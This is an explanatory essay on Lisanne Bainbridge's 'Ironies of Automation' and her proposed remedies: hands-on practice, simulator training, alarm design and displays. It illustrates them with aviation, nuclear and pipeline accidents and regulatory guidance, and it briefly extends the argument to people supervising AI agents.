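# Lisanne Bainbridge's remedies for the ironies of automation: training, displays and human-computer collaboration

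## The problem the remedies address, and when a human can take over

Lisanne Bainbridge is a cognitive psychologist who studied how people control industrial processes, such as the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces. In September 1982, while at University College London, she gave a talk on automation at a conference in Baden-Baden, West Germany. *Automatica* published a revised version in 1983 as a five-page "brief paper", *Ironies of Automation*. Strauch reported in a 2017 tribute of the same title that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing the paper by November 2016.

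Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Designers often automate a process because they think its operator (the person responsible for the process as it runs, such as a plant controller or a pilot) is unreliable. Yet Bainbridge argues that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She first explains why this happens, then reviews possible remedies, from manual practice and simulators to alarms, displays and computer support.

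The problem starts with what Bainbridge calls the "classic" approach to automation, in which designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator's job is then whatever the designers could not think how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to work out what has gone wrong.

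### What an operator loses by only watching

Physical skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge singled out gain and timing, which mean how large a correction to make and when to make it. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings above and below the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now control like a beginner. They have to wait for feedback after each action and cannot easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Because operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

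Bainbridge had little direct evidence of skill loss from automated systems. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA survey she drew on, knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill, but they did hear from trainers who had noticed it. One training manager described good first officers who seemed inactive or complacent when they moved to the older Boeing 707 after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training time. The case is suggestive at best, because complacency is a matter of attitude as well as skill.

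Surgery offers better measurements of how skills decay. Accuracy and speed suffer most from time away, according to the review *Surgery and technical skill decay*, which fits Bainbridge's remark about gain and timing. In two of the studies it covers, people who had become proficient at an exercise on a robotic-surgery simulator were slower, less accurate and more prone to error after 6 or 12 weeks without practice. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants took a median of six minutes longer a year after training and made 13 more errors, but they kept roughly three-quarters of the speed they had gained and two-thirds of the reduction in errors. These were learners who had taken a short course, and the results may not apply to a controller with twenty years' experience.

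Knowledge of the process also depends on practice. People retrieve what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom theory without practical exercises gives them facts they can't connect to the task. She reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have.

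Bainbridge calls the operator's current mental picture of the process "working storage". It contains few raw readings and consists mostly of the results of earlier predictions and decisions, including what the operator plans to do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes no part in moment-to-moment control has no such picture when an alarm sounds, and must act on minimal information if a quick response is needed.

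Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, meaning sustained attention to a source of information on which very little happens. From Norman Mackworth's experiments, she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to such a source for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She therefore assigned the detection of rare abnormalities to automatic alarms.

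Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of research and describe the decline in detection that Mackworth found as robust after the first half hour. Urging people to pay attention made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced the decline or removed it. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that later experiments found a decline within five minutes on some tasks. These experiments measure a falling chance of detection, which is weaker than Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible". Klein and Feltmate also urge caution in applying laboratory results to real work. Researchers still disagree about whether watchers become worse at telling signals from background, become reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop paying attention at times.

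Even a perfectly attentive operator could not check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see what the operator would base that assessment on.

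Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction. The agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and users who must approve one step after another stop looking closely at what they approve. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' accounts of their own experience. Mackworth's watchers had a different problem, too little to look at, so the closer parallel is with Bainbridge's point about people checking a machine that works faster than they do.

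### The paradox, and what Bainbridge claimed for her remedies

Bainbridge sums this up as the paradox that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". A person who controls the process by hand practises the skill, uses the knowledge and keeps the mental picture up to date by doing the work, but a monitor has to handle the same emergency without that preparation. Bainbridge concedes that manual control is no guarantee either, because operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at for their control task but may miss it in others.

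Bainbridge wrote only of "alleviating" the problems, and offered her remedies as suggestions for discussion. A remedy that suits a slow chemical process may be useless in a cockpit. She said the right choice for a given plant depends on the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how quickly and how often it or its controls fail, how much the product and the environment vary, how simple and cheap it is to shut down, and the qualities of the operator.

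Some of Bainbridge's proposals retain the classic division of labour and are meant to keep a monitoring operator able to take over. Others would keep the operator involved in decisions with a computer's help, going beyond the "Fitts list" approach of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best. She does not promise that either group will succeed, and she closes by raising the possibility that resolving the difficulties "will require even greater technological ingenuity than does classic automation".

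### Whether a human should respond at all

Before training operators or designing displays for emergencies, someone has to decide whether a person should respond to the failure at all. For Bainbridge, this depends mostly on the time available and the cost of stopping the process.

If shut-down is simple and inexpensive, the process should shut itself down. The harder cases are processes that must be kept stable because stopping them is too complex or costly, or impossible, as with an aircraft in flight. Manual shut-down is workable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. With less time, the operator may be able to "buy time" with overlearned responses, which are actions practised on a simulator until they need no thought. This requires engineers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If a failure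 requires more separate actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine should make some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Keeping people in the loop would not help with these failures, because even an operator in full on-line control would have had no earlier changes to notice, and so would have nothing useful in working storage.

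Strauch reads this passage differently, taking "reliable automatic response" to mean that operators need enough experience for their own reactions to become automatic. The context counts against this, because Bainbridge's alternative to the automatic response is not building the process, and she discusses overlearned human reactions separately, under slower failures. Strauch's reading would also make training the remedy for failures she had ruled out leaving to people.

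### An aircraft and a reactor

Bainbridge's example of a process that can fail within seconds is a pressurised water reactor, which she contrasts with an aircraft, a machine she classes as slow. The contrast is a little too simple, because an aircraft involves tasks of very different speeds, which Wiener and Curry describe as nested loops of control. The innermost loop includes damping an oscillation known as Dutch roll. This oscillation is usually too quick for a pilot to correct, so a device called a yaw damper does it automatically, with no involvement from the crew.

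The response to an engine failure at take-off can be split between machine and crew. On some twin-propeller aircraft, an "autofeather" device senses a loss of power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. The crew then secure the dead engine, add power on the other and continue the climb. On a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific. Because the response was split, the crew had to work out what the machine had just done, in very little time.

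The time an operator has to respond to a failure begins only when they learn of it. At cruising height a crew should have minutes, but only if they know that something is wrong. Wiener and Curry cite a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet. The aircraft was in a steep spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light, never noticed that their autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground.

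*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says nuclear plants' safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that allow less than 30 minutes for a response. For about half an hour after the plant signals to operators that safety action is needed, safety should not depend on anything they do. Operators may start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but they should be unable to switch off one that is responding correctly. If a plant's safety case relies on operators after the first half hour, its owner must show that they can detect and diagnose the fault, plan a response and act in time for the safety system to work.

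ONR thus assigns far more to automation than Bainbridge did, since she allowed manual shut-down after several minutes, but its reasoning is close to hers. Operators are most likely to make errors just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and are not yet fully aware of the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure of 30 minutes does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, so it cannot be used as a measure of how long working storage takes to build. The principles behind the rule are under revision, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

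European regulators, whom ONR quotes, make an exception for operator actions within the 30 minutes if the plant can justify them and its staff regularly rehearse the procedures in a full-scope simulator. That is close to Bainbridge's overlearned response. ONR itself would consider crediting a crane driver with a faster reaction, because the driver is already in on-line control of the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop.

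In March 1982, six months before Bainbridge's talk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was weighing the same choice. Its *Item B-17* concerned whether plants should automate some of the emergency actions then left to operators. The NRC assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. It warned that a more rigorous analysis could shift its cost-benefit score by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction, and gave the issue medium priority. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 American standard that set simple timing rules for choosing between operator action and automatic protection at the preliminary design stage. The NRC closed its inquiry in 2000 without new requirements because its staff judged that plants had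 addressed the concern in other ways, such as new emergency procedures and better operator training, including plant-specific simulators.

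## Manual practice and simulator training

Operators kept in reserve for emergencies need to practise controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let them do this for a short period in each shift, though she does not say how long the period should be or which tasks it should include. If a company finds this idea laughable, she adds, it must provide simulator practice instead.

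Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She mentions it while discussing what skill means to the person who has it. Operators who have kept their skill know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, they have a boring job that carries great responsibility. She does not report whether running the process manually at night improved the operators' control skills.

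### Matching the simulator to the skill

A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, such as how long a large vessel goes on heating after someone turns down the fuel, so Bainbridge did not think every operator needs an expensive one. Accurate fast reactions require a high-fidelity simulator, which closely reproduces the timing and feel of the real process, because the timing is part of what the operator has to learn. She considered that expense unavoidable where a plant depends on such reactions.

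Bainbridge applied similar reasoning to the mental skills of scheduling and diagnosis. Some faults produce a recognisable pattern on the control panel once the readings have settled, and trainees can learn these patterns from simple pictures of the panel. Pictures are enough only if the operator can safely wait for the readings to settle. If a fault shows in how the readings change over time, trainees need a dynamic simulator. But learning to recognise known faults does not teach people which corrective action to choose, or how to handle a fault they have never met.

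### Faults that nobody can simulate

Engineers cannot simulate an unknown fault, and they may not know enough about how the plant would behave to simulate one they have predicted but never seen. Bainbridge therefore concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, with less emphasis on specific responses. Simulators are still useful for this because trainers can present rare events that trainees don't know about. Trainees can then practise solving problems with the information they have, although nobody can teach them the system's unknown properties.

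Bainbridge thought it inadequate to rely on written procedures for unfamiliar events. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so designers expect the operator to notice when they don't fit and to fill the gaps. She therefore finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions "and then put them in the system to provide intelligence". Her last irony about training is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in it. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it, but those whose plant rarely needs them get very little.

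The 1983 paper says little about how to teach a general strategy. Bainbridge went further in *Processes underlying human performance* (1998), a chapter she wrote in 1995 for a book on aviation. There she matches the training method to the mental process the trainee has to learn. Her "simple processes" include telling two signals apart, knowing which control goes with which display, and making a movement of the right size. People learn these by repetition until they no longer have to think about them, and the practice should resemble the real task as closely as possible. Trainers should minimize errors so that trainees don't learn to associate a signal with the wrong response. Improvement can continue for a very long time. She cites a study of cigar rollers who kept getting better until they had made about five million cigars.

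She treats errors differently when the task is complex, meaning that the person has to build up an overview (her later term for the content of working storage) and choose between ways of working. Mistakes in such a task can be useful because trainees learn from them about the task and its limits. She recommends exercises in which trainees explore the task without a set target, practise recovering from a poor action, and consider several explanations for the same events. As in 1983, she wants them to learn by doing the task.

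The chapter also helps explain her doubts about procedures. People normally decide how to carry out an action in the circumstances of the moment, so they are "not by nature well suited to following standardised procedures". She repeats, more cautiously, that how much continuing training an operator needs may depend on how much of the work is automatic. She adds that a better interface or better procedures may reduce the need for training, a qualification missing from the 1983 paper.

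### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of people who monitor automation for a living and must sometimes work without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, started from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' "hand-eye" skills, scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

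Airline pilots keep flying, but automatic systems do much of the work. Casner and colleagues therefore tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing). They flew parts of the route on autopilot, parts by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and parts by hand with only the basic instruments.

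During the arrival, pilots strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only 16 pilots. The missed approach, when a lot happens quickly, was harder, and pilots flying by hand failed to hold 14 of the 64 required speeds. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised even sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

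The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Only one completed all three phases without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one could still tune a radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate the older equipment. Casner and colleagues traced the more serious errors to pilots who did not look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

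The experimenters also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong and said so, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots flew by them until they triggered a stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

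These results change what hands-on practice should include. Bainbridge discussed it mainly as a way to maintain manual skill, but the pilots' manual skill had lasted better than their mental skills. A crew that switches off the autopilot but keeps the map, the flight director and the navigation computer gets too little practice, if any, at the mental skills. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director by hand is enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend practising the mental skills more often, in flight or in recurrent training, and think computer-based simulators might be good enough for this. Bainbridge likewise thought that some diagnostic training doesn't need expensive equipment.

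The study is weaker evidence that practice works. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment could not measure how much skill each had lost. Casner and colleagues also did not give any of them extra practice and test them again. Recent practice at hand flying made no significant difference to performance during the arrival or the approach. Pilots who reported at least some recurrent training in puzzling instrument readings handled the instrument faults no better than the others. Only seven pilots reported such training, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result still casts some doubt on adding training hours as a solution.

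The pilots' attention may matter as much as their practice. Roughly every two minutes, the experimenters asked them what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and so had lost the ability to navigate themselves. This is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if inattentive pilots had always been poorer navigators.

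### Drills and surprises

The training in puzzling readings may have failed to help because the pilots had practised only a few familiar failures. An earlier experiment by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams supports this explanation. They put 18 active 747 pilots through emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before.

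The simulator was equally realistic in both parts of the experiment, so fidelity cannot explain the difference. In a standard drill, pilots know what is coming and when, so they do not have to recognise the emergency before dealing with it. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Experimental evidence supports this advice, as unpredictable and varied simulator training improves how pilots later handle unexpected situations. Bainbridge similarly suggested giving trainees events that only the trainer knows about.

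This problem also occurs outside aviation. Strauch notes that the operators involved in a 2010 pipeline rupture in Michigan had trained on simulators, but their sessions had become routine and had not prepared them to recognise the rupture. A company can therefore have a good simulator and meet its training requirement every year, yet teach its staff little beyond the exercises they repeat.

### The San Francisco crash

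On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. Strauch uses the accident to show why companies may not adopt Bainbridge's proposal of hands-on practice. He writes that the airline required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), gives a milder account, in which the airline's policy emphasised the full use of automation and "did not encourage manual flight during line operations" (ordinary passenger service). A board presentation, *Operational Factors*, adds that Asiana's pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet.

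The crew were too high on a visual approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The correct approach speed was 137 knots, according to the NTSB (Strauch gives 132). By the time the instructor added power, at about 90 feet, the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots and could no longer climb away.

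The NTSB thought that with more manual flying of the 777 in training, the pilot would "most likely" have recognised the falling speed and added power. In its presentation, it described an experienced pilot who "lacked critical flying skills". This was the pilot's first visual approach outside a simulator without the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the descent, and the simulator practice had been unlike the situation at San Francisco. In a letter to the airline (2014), the NTSB recommended more manual flying in training and on regular flights.

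The NTSB did not, however, list the airline's automation policy among the contributing causes. Those included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, the inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, poor training in visual approaches, and the crew's fatigue. The pilot had misunderstood how the automation controlled speed, and more hand flying would not necessarily have corrected that. The accident is a reasonable argument for combining manual practice with better training in the automatic systems, but not for replacing that training with manual practice.

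Strauch describes a cruise-ship accident with a similar mixture of problems. The captain and his deputy had entered unsuitable settings into the ship's automatic navigation system and then left the bridge. The second mate, who knew nothing about the settings, found the ship making large turns. He switched to manual steering and made the turns worse, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. The captain and his deputy ran back and had enough skill to steady the ship, although they did not understand the cause either. This gives some support for practising manual control even when operators cannot know everything about the automation.

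Regular hand flying could also help an airline identify pilots who cannot do it well. Strauch recounts the crash of a Jetstream 41 at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. Its captain had needed two attempts to pass each of two flight examinations, and had trouble with instrument approaches in both. A colleague said that the captain usually left such approaches to the autopilot. The pilot still had to control the speed on this aircraft, and on a snowy night the captain let it fall too low while concentrating on the flight path. Bainbridge describes how automation erodes a skill that the operator once had, but this captain may never have fully mastered manual flying, and the autopilot made that harder to see.

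### What regulators require, and who pays

US airlines must now train their pilots in several kinds of manual flying. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed readings, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from stalls, upsets and bounced landings. The FAA also recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. Pilots should be able to practise with different combinations of automation switched off, and the captain should decide when it is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue.

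The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift is a quota of this kind, and neither her paper nor the pilot studies show how much practice is enough. Leaving the decision to the captain avoids an arbitrary number and keeps crews from practising in bad conditions just to make up their hours. But a busy or reluctant crew can always find a reason to leave the autopilot on.

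The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flight in their operating policies, and makes every pilot on the crew responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand. US rules require airlines to provide manual training, but the FAA only recommends manual practice in everyday service, which is closer to what Bainbridge first proposed.

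Strauch points out that training costs money and earns no revenue, so a company has little economic reason to provide more than its regulator requires. Manufacturers also keep adding functions that operators have to learn. He cites a 2013 FAA review that found that in many cases pilots taught themselves to use the automation during unsupervised flights with passengers aboard. The incentive to train is particularly weak when automation rarely fails, because the company will seldom see a return on the training it buys, yet this is where Bainbridge thought training was most needed.

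Some 35 years after the original paper, Strauch concluded that the ironies remained unresolved and would probably stay that way as long as people had to stand by for failures that designers did not foresee. He was more optimistic about safety. Accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear plants had become less frequent, which he attributed partly to better operator training, along with more reliable equipment, improved procedures and closer oversight. He did not try to separate their effects, so the falling accident rate does not show how much of the improvement came from practice.

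## Alarms and displays

Even a well-practised operator first has to find out that something is wrong. People are poor at watching for very rare events, so Bainbridge wanted operators to have "artificial assistance, if necessary even alarms on alarms" wherever they must notice such an event quickly. She does not explain "alarms on alarms", but elsewhere in the paper she asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working, so she probably meant a second alarm to report the failure of the first. Casner and colleagues showed that her question matters in practice when they secretly disabled a warning system in their simulator.

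Alarms also have to show the operator where to look. A large plant has many control loops, each of which measures a variable and adjusts something to hold it steady, and Bainbridge thought operators could not get to the right part of the plant quickly without alarms. She preferred to add alarm analysis, which automatically processes many alarms to show which ones matter and what caused them. One fault can disturb several variables and set off several alarms at once, and she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator. She did not describe how alarm analysis should work.

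Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed much of the trouble on alarms that sound a buzzer or flash a message whenever one instrument's reading crosses a single threshold. These alarms multiply easily and are often unreliable, and people who hear too many false ones may silence them. Strauch cites a 1987 train accident that killed 16 passengers and crew, which investigators attributed to silenced alarms. On the cruise ship whose second mate made its turns worse, the captain and his deputy had earlier raised the steering limit to stop the alarms that sounded when the ship reached it, which let the automatic system move the rudder further.

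People often suggest keeping monitors alert by giving them more to detect. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Operators who distrust a computer may end up doing its work as well as checking it. She cites a study, reported by Ephrath in a talk, in which performance was worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. She gives no figures from the study.

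### Faults that automation hides

An alarm that sounds when a variable leaves its normal range may come too late if an automatic controller is holding the variable in place. Sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but when a fault develops gradually, the controller makes larger and larger corrections, and the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and concluded that the automation should also monitor unusual movements in the variables.

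She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The Fitts lists of human and machine strengths include "graceful degradation" as a human strength, meaning that people's performance declines gradually when conditions get worse. She did not want engineers to copy this in computers, because an operator will have trouble detecting a gradual failure.

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco when its outer right engine failed to respond to the throttle and then lost power. Strauch uses the flight to illustrate Bainbridge's argument. In his account, the autopilot could no longer hold the course, sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), however, the captain disconnected the autopilot himself,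 to lower the nose faster and regain speed.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. The flight recorder shows that the autopilot at first kept the aircraft nearly level by turning the control wheel about 7 degrees to the left. A minute after the engine flamed out, the wheel had reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, about 67 seconds later, the aircraft was in a 64-degree bank. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard suffered serious injuries.

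The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The crew knew about the engine problem but not how close the autopilot was to its limit. The main cue to this was the angle of the control wheel, which the captain was not holding. A warning when the wheel passed 15 degrees would have come more than a minute and a half before he disconnected the autopilot.

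Masking explains only part of the accident. For most of the last minute, the captain's attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right, but he was looking almost only at the falling airspeed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

Norman compares this flight with one on which an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak in one wing. The second officer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it to the captain, who then saw that the control wheel had turned. By the time the crew found the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman suggests that a first officer flying in place of the autopilot would probably have remarked on the corrections as they grew. He wanted automation to provide this sort of continual feedback,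 and he blamed the lack of it for accidents that others attributed to automation itself. He admitted that designers did not yet know how to present it well.

### Warnings that people misread

A crew can see that an automatic system has failed without knowing why. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable speed readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked its Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed, killing all 228 people aboard.

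French accident investigators, in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), criticised the messages the crew received. The aircraft's computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and did not identify the speed measurements as the cause. The messages also changed rapidly, and reading them took time and attention that the crew needed to control the aircraft. Alarm analysis should solve this kind of problem by showing the operator the cause first.

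The stall warning on Air France 447 was correct and hard to miss. It sounded more than 70 times, according to AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). At one point it sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots mentioning it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The BEA found that other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to treat stall warnings as spurious. In that condition, moderate turbulence can easily trigger a brief warning. The warning's repeated starts and stops also confused the captain, who had been out of the cockpit when the trouble began. But a better alarm might not have been enough, because the BEA also criticised the pilots' training. They had practised responding to the stall warning only at low altitude and when they expected it.

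Operators can misread alarms for much longer when the consequences are out of sight. On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Strauch writes that alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators attributed them to "column separation", a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. So they raised the pressure, which is the wrong thing to do if the pipe has burst.

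The rupture went undiscovered for over 17 hours. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), Enbridge started the line twice in that time, and the startups accounted for 81% of the estimated 843,444 gallons released. Canada's National Energy Board records that the control room learned of the rupture from a call to its emergency line.

The operators had some reason to expect a column separation. Three had occurred on the line in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month before the rupture, according to InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert interviewed for the article, said that 99 times out of 100 the alarms are false. If this rough estimate is close, an operator who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be correct.

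Bainbridge's 1998 chapter describes how a person's understanding of a situation can become so self-consistent that they notice only information that fits it. This seems to have happened to a whole team in Edmonton. The operators called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Strauch quotes the investigators' finding that a subordinate became "the de facto team leader" because his conclusions explained what the team was seeing.

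Staff at the same control centre had made a similar mistake in 1991, when they misread alarms from a ruptured line in Minnesota as column separation and instrument error and kept pumping oil into it for more than an hour. To prevent a repeat, Enbridge adopted a "10-minute rule" for cases in which operators were unsure. The Tyee (2012) reports that in 2010 a manager who knew the history of the rule still gave permission for another restart. The National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures. Clearer alarms would have helped the operators, but staff also failed to follow the rule that Enbridge already had for such cases.

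### Target values and wired instruments

Displays can help operators judge whether automatic control is working if they show what the values should be. This is simple when a variable has one fixed range, but in a batch process the acceptable range may change from one stage to the next. One solution is a computer-generated display that shows the range for the current stage.

Bainbridge thought that using a computer to show the correct values on a screen only raised the same problems in a different form. The operator will not watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails. If the computer can work out the correct values, it should also be able to compare them with the actual ones and sound the alarm. And operators who have always used computer-generated displays may have serious difficulty if those displays fail in an emergency.

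She therefore endorsed an "ironic but sensible" suggestion that the main process information should come from instruments wired directly to the plant, with software displays for quantitative detail. Jervis and Pope had made the suggestion in a 1977 report for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Operators could still see the most important readings if the computer failed. Direct wiring doesn't protect against a faulty sensor, though. On the Air France A330, an instrument wired straight to a blocked probe would have been just as wrong.

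### Displays matched to the task or the person

Software also makes it easier to build compatible displays, which match how the operator thinks about the task and so take little effort to read. Bainbridge wrote that the possibilities had inspired so much creative speculation that it seemed "rather mean" to point out the practical difficulties.

One possibility was to show only the data relevant to the current mode of operation, such as start-up, routine running or maintenance. But a display that is ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. For example, a designer may leave out a variable because nobody needs it during routine running, even though it would be the first to show a particular fault.

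Another proposal was to match the display to the operator's type of skill. Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, which roughly means practised reactions, the use of known rules, and reasoning from an understanding of the process. Bainbridge objected that the same person may do the same task in different ways, depending on how uncertain the situation is. A display chosen for an expert's usual way of working could therefore confuse that expert in an unfamiliar emergency. Operators with time to spare could ask for a different display, but this would add work for those under time pressure. Rouse suggested that the computer might identify which type of skill the operator was using and change the display to suit, though he did not say how. Bainbridge replied that nobody knew how much such changes would confuse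 operators who had not asked for them.

In the Air France accident, the flight director bars disappeared and reappeared several times without any action by the crew. The BEA thought that their return made them seem more credible and could have influenced how the pilot flying responded to the stall warning. The accident suggests that display changes a crew didn't request can mislead them under pressure, although these changes were triggered by flight data rather than by the pilot's type of skill.

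Bainbridge also gave practical rules for software displays. Operators should always have at least one source for each type of information that they cannot easily work out from another type. A plan of the equipment's layout, for example, does not show how its parts work together. Operators should not have to page between screens to get the information for one decision, or to find out about abnormal conditions in a part of the process they are not thinking about. She wanted researchers to concentrate on making displays compatible with each other rather than finding the best display for each function separately. She was more optimistic about letting operators design their own interfaces, which she thought might make the job more interesting.

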